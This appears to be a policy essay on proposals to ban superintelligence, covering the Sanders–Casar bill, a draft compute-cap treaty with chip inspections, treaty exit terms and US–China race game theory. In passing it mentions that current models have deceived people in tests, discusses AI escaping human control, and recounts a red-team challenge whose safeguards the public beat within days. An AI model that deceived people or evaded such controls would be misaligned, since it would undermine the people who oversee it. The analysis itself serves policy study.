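*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary of their plan, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means dissolving them. It compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built, though that might come too late if the sponsors are right about the danger.

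The sponsors have changed their definition of superintelligence once. Their summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some existing models arguably do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The bill as introduced covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This definition is narrower, but a court would still have to decide which tasks to count, and nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity.

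The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Current models have deceived people in tests, so the bill might ban them too if read strictly.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Several employees of AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But President Trump told the UN that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and nobody had reported a vote on it by early December.

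Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to seek such an agreement with the State Department's help, but it doesn't specify the terms.

### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is a November 2025 draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has 15 articles, with a commentary on each. The researchers say their numbers are best guesses and that no government yet has the political will to sign.

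Members would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in their territory from building it. The draft, much like the Sanders bill, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It makes the ban enforceable by having officials treat any unauthorised AI development above certain limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore measure compute, and nobody would have to prove what a system could do.

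The draft sets three limits:

- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- No one may use more than 10²³ operations to retrain a model that existed before the treaty.
- Anyone who wants to use more than 10²² operations needs approval and has to accept monitoring.

The upper cap is low enough that many existing models exceed it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using these models but could not improve them much. The Sanders bill would start its pause at ten times the draft's cap, and the 2025 Senate bill would start federal oversight at a hundred times. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because they expected methods to improve before any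 treaty took effect. Their limits also count reinforcement learning, so companies could not use it to get around them, as Kaplan fears they would with a limit on perplexity.

For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to attend and approve the run in writing. They would check that the run used only methods from an approved list, and officials could halt it if the model showed worrying abilities. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above the cap.

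### Finding and watching the chips

Governments would struggle to enforce these limits without knowing where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Few individuals own that many, so the rule would mostly affect companies, universities and governments.

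Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly chip clusters of different sizes could reach the limits, assuming that the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision format. They propose registering the largest clusters first.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
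| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |

This schedule comes from an appendix, and its deadlines conflict with the treaty text, which requires every group of more than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility within 120 days. The difference matters because slightly fewer than 100 chips could complete a forbidden run in about four months, while inspectors were still looking for them.

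Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 or more H100 chips from their size, their heat and the power lines that supply them. To find smaller ones, governments would need sales records, interviews with technicians, undercover operations and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with fewer than about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so official sales records would miss a large stock.

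New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, two or three firms make most of the specialised memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Members would sell chips to outsiders only with special permission. China's growing chip industry will make the manufacturing bottleneck less useful.

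Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips were doing. Unlike a nuclear test, a training run cannot be detected from abroad, so they would have to work inside the data centres. They could install cameras, measure power use and repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Security features built into the chips might eventually replace some inspections, but Scher and colleagues expect good security features to take two to five years to develop.

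The draft treaty would allow challenge inspections of suspicious sites, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would first have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory, much as Russia can under the biological weapons treaty. To compensate, the draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies. It also allows members to punish a breach with sanctions and, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb the data centre involved.

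### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

Even perfect inspections would not keep a compute cap effective for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If a model needs *C* operations today and the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years it needs

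*C* / *r*ᵗ

If the number of operations needed to train a model falls threefold each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ now would need about 1.7 × 10²¹ in ten years, well below even the draft's monitoring threshold. Training it on 16 H100s would take about 200 years today but about 30 hours in ten years, and no one would have to declare the chips.

The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after ten years | Years until 10²⁴ is enough | Years until 10²² is enough |
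|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| 2-fold | 9.8 × 10²² | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 4-fold | 9.5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Governments could lower the cap every year to keep up, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of ordinary progress by itself. A different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

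They therefore conclude, reluctantly, that a treaty has to restrict research as well as training. Members would forbid or closely supervise work on more efficient training methods for general AI, on ways to spread training across many hidden sites, and on better AI chips. They would also stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the forbidden work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. These restrictions are much stricter than those of Breit's wartime committee, which kept fission results out of journals while the research went on.

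Enforcing research limits would mean keeping track of researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Inspectors would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in organisations that had done AI research. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. These measures might catch a large secret programme, but Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

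A cap on training might slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, even without a research ban. Researchers often need large experiments to find out whether a method works, and companies have less reason to pay for them if they cannot use the results. Nuclear engineering similarly slowed when construction declined. But a company that cannot buy more compute has a stronger reason to use what it has efficiently. A strict worldwide cap would probably slow the fall overall, while a loose cap that companies expected to end soon would probably speed it up.

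Newer estimates leave it uncertain how fast methods improve. In January 2025 Amodei guessed about fourfold a year. Later that year Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that most of the measured gains since 2012 came from a few changes that help large models much more than small ones. If so, methods would improve more slowly for people who had to stay under a low cap, and the threefold figure may be too high for a world with a treaty. But all these estimates come from before AI was doing much of the research. The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's models in 2026 combines better methods with more compute, so it does not show how fast methods alone are improving.

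AI's growing role in research creates a bigger problem for the draft. Scher and colleagues designed it for the models of 2025, which they thought could not contribute much to building superintelligence simply by running. They warned that if models that could do so appeared, governments would have to control how people used AI as well as how they trained it, and that this might be impossible. A year later, developers were already using models to help build the next ones. A treaty signed now would therefore have to stop existing models from doing forbidden research, which inspectors would find much harder to check than a training run.

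### How an agreement would begin and end

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI, including first-strike cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. The two governments would next notify each other of large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most important systems. In the third stage they would negotiate the treaty's limits and test ways of verifying them, and in the fourth the treaty would take effect. In the fifth, researchers would try to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, which might take decades. In the last stage, the world would build superintelligence. The draft therefore proposes a very long moratorium, whereas the Sanders bill would ban superintelligence permanently.

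The treaty would have no end date. Possible conditions for lifting the limits include expert agreement that methods for controlling superintelligence work and a record of success lasting years. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to surrender or disable all its large groups of chips. After leaving, it could still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms severely restrict the right to leave, but a country that kept its chips could start racing to build superintelligence as soon as the notice expired.

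Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such an agreement should end. Governments first have to agree on its purpose. One government might fear AI that escapes human control, another engineered pandemics and another mass unemployment, and progress on one risk would not reassure governments worried about another. Finke reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set specific criteria for ending once its purpose was achieved. They mainly deal with how members can leave.

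Finke distinguishes conditions for relaxing a limit, for example by raising a compute cap, from conditions for ending the agreement. A good condition should reflect the danger, be easy to verify, leave governments some freedom and preferably have worked before. The first two often conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify, but its passing is no evidence that AI is safe. Progress in safety research is a better guide to the danger, but people will disagree about how much is enough.

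Even tests that seem objective can mislead. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A long period without AI accidents would not be reliable evidence either, because the limits might have prevented accidents. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident deliberately.

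Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The right to leave is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and Finke would drop it if no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so.

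Under this plan, any member that wanted to resume could let the limits expire by refusing both the conditions and the extension, whether or not AI had become safe. Under the draft treaty, the limits stay until the United States and China both agree to change them. Finke's agreement also caps only compute. If methods kept improving threefold a year, then after five years a cap of 10²⁴ operations would allow models as capable as those that had needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start. A fixed cap without limits on research could therefore be useful for only about five years. A short term may still be more realistic, because governments are more likely to accept a strict limit if they can see how it could end.

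### Surveillance, concentrated power and lost benefits

The draft treaty would give governments considerable power over researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that this has precedent, since the United States already inspects nuclear plants, restricts the publication of nuclear research and controls exports of sensitive technology. They would limit the new powers through a narrow legal scope, openness and shared international control. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because governments ran nuclear weapons research from early on, whereas universities everywhere teach AI and millions of people know the basics. American courts have also never settled whether secrecy rules for privately produced nuclear research violate freedom of speech.

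The treaty would also concentrate power in two governments. The United States and China could amend it by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, one to ten people might hold more power than anyone in history, with little public oversight, and a superintelligence nobody could control would endanger everyone. This is a good reason to prefer the treaty to an unrestrained race, but it doesn't justify giving other countries so little say. The draft does allow the Council to expand.

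The objection about lost benefits is harder to answer. People could keep today's AI and develop specialised systems, but they would give up more capable general models, perhaps for decades. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous and how useful those models would be. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, which is equivalent to 800 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If more capable AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, about 60 million people would die during a ten-year delay whom AI could have saved, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. But if the risk were only 1 percent and AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would lead to 300 million deaths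 while avoiding at most 80 million expected deaths.

This calculation leaves out future generations and the possibility that a ban fails. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, while counting the chance of failure would weaken it. People who accept the same principles can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a ban because they disagree about the facts. Lifting the limits as soon as they are no longer needed would reduce the harm from delay under any of these assumptions, so the conditions for ending an agreement deserve as much attention as the limits themselves.

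### Public and diplomatic support

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. The statement sets no end date, unlike the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed within weeks, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

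The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The 64 percent includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superintelligence after enough testing, and respondents did not have to weigh a ban against the risk that China would continue developing it. Finke thinks public support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain but notes that there is little evidence from most other countries.

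Governments have so far backed much weaker measures. According to Aguirre, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared at the UN in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 November Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, but he had no power to make them negotiate.

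Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security two weeks before Guterres's November appeal. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. A joint declaration by the United States and China would be the first step towards the draft treaty.

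## Whether rival states would keep to a ban

A ban on superintelligence would last only if the United States and China both expected to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when that would be the case.

### A race as a game between two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to stop or to race towards superintelligence, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If both stop, each gets 5. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If both race, neither gains an advantage and each gets 0. But if either races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, in which case both get −100 instead.

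On average, a state that races alone can expect

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

This exceeds the payoff of 5 from a joint stop only if *p* is below about 4.5 percent. The table gives one state's average payoff at three levels of danger.

| What happens | *p* = 0 | *p* = 2% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 10 | 7.8 | −1 |
| Both stop | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both race | 0 | −2 | −10 |
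| It stops alone | −10 | −11.8 | −19 |

If *p* is 2 percent, the states face a prisoner's dilemma and both race. If it is 10 percent, neither is tempted to break a joint stop, but a state that expects its rival to race should still race, because racing gives it −10 and stopping gives it −19. Racing remains the better response to a racing rival for any *p* below 100 percent. In the 10 percent case, which game theorists call a trust dilemma, two states that agree about the danger and would both prefer to stop can still end up racing because each doubts the other.

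The amount of trust they need depends on the danger. If a state thinks its rival will stop with probability *q*, stopping is the better choice when

*q* > (10 − 10*p*) / (5 + 100*p*)

If *p* is 5 percent, the state has to be 95 percent sure that its rival will keep to the ban. At 10 percent it has to be 60 percent sure, and at 20 percent only 32 percent. Inspections can provide some of this confidence. They also make misplaced trust less harmful, because a state that discovers a breach early can resume its own work before it falls far behind.

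The example assumes that two racers are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one. If each racer instead has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, a state that joins a race adds to the danger it faces. If *p* is above 10 percent, stopping is then the best choice whatever the rival does. People who say that stopping alone would be pointless are therefore assuming that a second racer adds little risk.

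### A model in which a moratorium serves self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use a more detailed game-theory model to argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven researchers are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

In their model, two states choose once between racing and pausing. If a state that raced gets to superintelligence first, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control, with ruinous results for both. If a state that paused gets there first, there is no such risk. Racing saves time, and so raises a state's chance of winning. Four other quantities matter:

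- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, with 0 meaning that the two are equal.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- *C* is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is high, a lead in capability is less likely to decide the race.

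If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)). Let *P* be a state's own chance of winning in that case, and let *B* be 0.15/σ, which measures how much racing helps. A state does best to pause, provided its rival pauses too, if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15)(1 − *e*^(−*B*))(1 − *P*) − 1

It does best to pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15)(*e*^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1

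These formulas give the following minimum values of *C*:

| Situation | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal states, less to win (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader, Δ = 0.1, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Laggard in the same race | 2.8 | 13.4 |

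When *W* is 1, total defeat is worth 0, so a *C* of 1.6 means that catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Anyone who thinks human extinction is many times worse than losing to a rival should accept a figure that high. In the simpler game above, victory is 20 points above defeat and catastrophe is 90 points below it, so *C* is 4.5. That value makes a joint pause worthwhile for equal rivals. When σ is 0.1, a state would not pause alone, so a joint pause again depends on trust. When σ is 0.2, a state would do best to pause even if its rival raced.

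A leader gives up little by pausing, since it will probably win anyway, while a laggard's best hope may be to cut corners. If the gap is large, the leader may do best to pause even though the laggard does best to race, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

They list several limits of their analysis. Real states would choose repeatedly and could pick something between racing and pausing. More than two states may be involved, which would probably make a moratorium harder. States may also disagree about the danger, and their leaders have to win elections.

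The model has two other weaknesses. First, its version of a pause is closer to very careful development. A state that pauses can still build superintelligence, and about 18 percent of the time it does so before an equal rival that races. Nobody would win under a real ban, so the leader would give up more than the model implies. Second, the model uses the 15 percent figure to set both the danger of racing and the time racing saves, although the two are not linked in reality.

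Roussel and colleagues think governments are starting to take the danger more seriously. They cite open letters, opinion polls, international summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, so concern among experts and the public has not moved American policy steadily in one direction.

### Why winning might not be worth it

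Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival about to lose would have a strong reason to attack first. The racing states would also have little time to make sure they could control what they built. And if the United States won, whoever controlled the superintelligence would have enough power to overturn the democracy that the race was meant to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state does best by cooperating if it can trust the others to do the same, and that states should cooperate.

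This argument is a good answer to people who assume that winning the race would make them safe. It is less persuasive to a government that accepts all of it but still expects its rival to race, because showing that a race is bad for everyone does not show that stopping alone is better. A government might also think its lead is large enough to win without hurrying. And if superintelligence would bring only a moderate advantage, the danger of an attack is smaller, but so is the reward for racing.

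### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for AI and wanted states to deter one another instead. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Since every major power can do some of this, Hendrycks and colleagues thought such deterrence already existed and that governments should make it more stable.

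In the game, sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. With *p* at 2 percent, racing alone is worth 7.8. If sabotage succeeds with probability *k* and leaves both sides at 0, racing alone is worth 7.8(1 − *k*), which falls below 5 once *k* is above 36 percent. The threat of sabotage could therefore deter a race even if the sabotage would probably fail.

The calculation leaves out the danger of carrying out the threat. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power, and a government that doubts its rival would dare to do it has no reason to be deterred. It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI companies improve their models continually, and a decisive improvement might be a new method that satellites cannot detect. An attacker could therefore strike too late or hit a project that was no threat.

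Sabotage may also only delay a rival. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. An AI developer could likewise spread its chips over more sites and keep copies of its models. The threat of sabotage has some value as a last resort for enforcing a ban that both sides have accepted, because they would have agreed on what counts as a breach. Without such an agreement, each side has to guess what the other will tolerate.

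### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The American and Chinese governments both rejected a slowdown when Amodei called for one in September 2026. Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, and that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

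Beijing objected in particular that Amodei's essay asked for a speed limit on both countries while also asking Washington to keep the best chips from China so that America would stay ahead. The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The complaint has some force, because a joint pause that preserves an American lead is worth much less to China than to the United States, as the laggard's higher threshold in Roussel and colleagues' model suggests.

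Chinese leaders talk about the risk of losing control of AI. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the institute behind the draft treaty, collects this and other statements. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries", and China's UN ambassador said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI wants a halt and chose quotations that give grounds for hope, but none of the official statements it collected offers to stop or slow Chinese development. They show that Beijing considers loss of control a proper subject for negotiation, which is useful but far short of accepting a ban.

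Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, which is to meet again by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily about superintelligence in the stricter sense. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

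When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination to keep it under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the one new commitment, the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

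Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which probably explains why the two leaders could reach it. Neither government wants a machine to start a war, so neither gave up anything it wanted. A limit on frontier training would be much harder to agree on. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told Forlini that the two governments had not even agreed on which models to test, or how.

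### Chips, copying and open models

The United States has far more computing power than China. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch had data on, while China had about 15 percent. Much of the American strategy is to preserve this gap. Bessent said that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier model. In November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power.

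Chip controls make it safer for the United States to slow down by lengthening its lead over China, but they also give China reason to think that American talk of safety is a cover for holding it back. In an Associated Press story on Beijing's response to Amodei, carried by ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington was also restricting China's access to computing power. Washington could relax some controls in return for inspections, but China could then keep the chips and leave the agreement.

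The controls may also weaken over time. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times in July expected further curbs to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, compliance with a ban will be harder to check.

Distillation lets a company catch up without matching its rival's computing power. The company asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of stealing from American AI laboratories on an "industrial scale" (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)). China's foreign ministry said there was no evidence for this (Zhou's *China urges US to abandon bias following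 AI IP claims* (2026)). In September three American security agencies repeated the charge, and China's commerce ministry replied that many AI companies use distillation.

If followers can easily copy the leader, winning the race is worth less. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this makes a moratorium easier to accept. The leader's restraint also slows everyone who learns from its AI systems. Suppose a Chinese company stays six months behind American companies by copying them. If the American companies stopped for a year, it could catch up in the first six months but would then have to make its own discoveries.

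Open models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to reconcile with a ban. Chinese companies have released many of them, and Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so each more capable release raises the level of AI that would remain available after a ban began. The open models of 2026 are not superintelligent, but they can help with research, and a government that wanted to cheat could build on them.

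### Does restraint by the careful help the careless?

The most common objection to slowing down alone is that if the most careful developers hold back, less careful ones may reach dangerous capabilities first and will have more say over how everyone uses them. More made this objection to Joy, and Amodei makes it about authoritarian states.

An invented example shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose two developers are racing to build superintelligence, and the careful one has a 90 percent chance of beating the careless one if it hurries. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10 percent if the careful developer wins and 20 percent if the careless one does, so the total risk is 11 percent. Slowing down would halve the careful developer's risk to 5 percent but make the careless one more likely to win. The total risk would still fall as long as the careless developer's chance of winning stayed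 below 40 percent. Restraint is therefore likely to reduce the risk when the careful developer has a long lead and a clear plan for the extra time. If the lead is short or there is no such plan, restraint could increase the risk.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, takes both sides seriously in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that safety work takes time, and that if there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing down, ruling that out amounts to saying that in those cases "our plan is to die". He thinks there is a strong case for "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to stop without waiting to learn whether it will be needed.

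Carlsmith is less sure that restraint would work in practice, especially between countries. He agrees with the MIRI treaty that governments could control chips much more easily than research on better methods, and this may limit how long states that distrust each other can keep to an agreement. He also worries that restraint could give authoritarian governments an advantage, or concentrate power in whichever body controls AI development.

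Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. A halt is easier to design, but researchers need to continue some work to learn how to control stronger models. An international body that approved each step might have to share secret methods among its members, which would help the less capable ones catch up. States that trust each other too little for green-lighting can still agree to a halt, but they will then find it hard to agree on how to resume development.

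Preparing to stop is much easier to defend than stopping unilaterally. Ways of checking what a data centre is doing are useful whether or not China joins a ban, and developing them doesn't give a careless rival a lead. The objection that stopping helps careless developers applies only to an actual stop, and mainly when the careful developers aren't far enough ahead to pause without being overtaken.

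### When leaders disagree about the danger

So far both states have had the same *p*. If their estimates differ, one unworried leader can be enough to start a race. Suppose one leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent. The first expects 8.9 from racing alone, which is better than the 5 from a joint stop, and will race whatever the other does. The second would much prefer a joint stop, but because the first will race, the second expects −20 from racing and −28 from stopping alone, and so races too.

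A false belief about the other leader can do the same damage. Two leaders who both put *p* at 10 percent will race if each thinks there is only an even chance that the other takes the danger seriously, because each needs to be 60 percent sure. Compton made a mistake of this kind about Germany in 1942. Americans who say that China is racing to superintelligence often point to companies. Roussel and colleagues mention one argument that cites a plan by Alibaba's chief executive to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That plan is much weaker evidence of what Xi would do if the United States offered to stop than of what Alibaba intends.

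Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that an AI catastrophe would threaten both the United States and China but disagreed about how likely it was. In September, the article reports, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10 percent. Trump has not given a figure, but his dismissal of guardrails suggests that he thinks the danger is small. His remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he also thinks the winner's advantage is very large, and both beliefs favour racing.

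Leaders cannot settle the disagreement by talking alone, because each side gains if the other becomes frightened and stops. A professor at the University of Hong Kong dismissed Amodei's essay as "self-serving" because it appeared while the American lead was shrinking. Chinese warnings about loss of control invite the same suspicion in Washington. To be believed, a government would have to give up something it values, for example by halting its own largest training runs for a few months and letting the other side check. Eisenhower's conditional offer in 1958 to halt nuclear testing is a model for this. Joint tests by scientists from both countries would also help, because each side would find the results harder to dismiss as propaganda. The September dialogue could arrange such tests, although neither government has published a commitment to them.

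### Other countries, companies and future leaders

A ban would also have to hold among other states. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain, since any of them might race. But most countries have no chance of building superintelligence first. In the simple game, such a country gets a payoff of −10 or a catastrophe if anyone races, so it should want a ban however small the danger is. Most governments might therefore support one. The difficult cases are the few countries that could become serious competitors, or that would rent out data centres to whoever had left the agreement. The United States and China could put heavy pressure on these countries while they and their partners controlled the chip supply.

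Use of AI by terrorists and criminals is a more promising subject for talks. Before the September summit, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group expected the two sides to explore principles for keeping these groups from using AI to attack financial systems or infrastructure, which neither government wants. Cooperating would give officials practice in sharing sensitive information. It might also give both countries a reason to restrict the release of the most dangerous open models, but it would not make either slow down.

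Each state also contains groups with their own interests. Companies lobby the government, armies want new weapons, and an American president has to think about the next election. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also stressed the value of AI in global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult. A company could also break a ban without its government's approval, and the other side might not believe that the government hadn't known.

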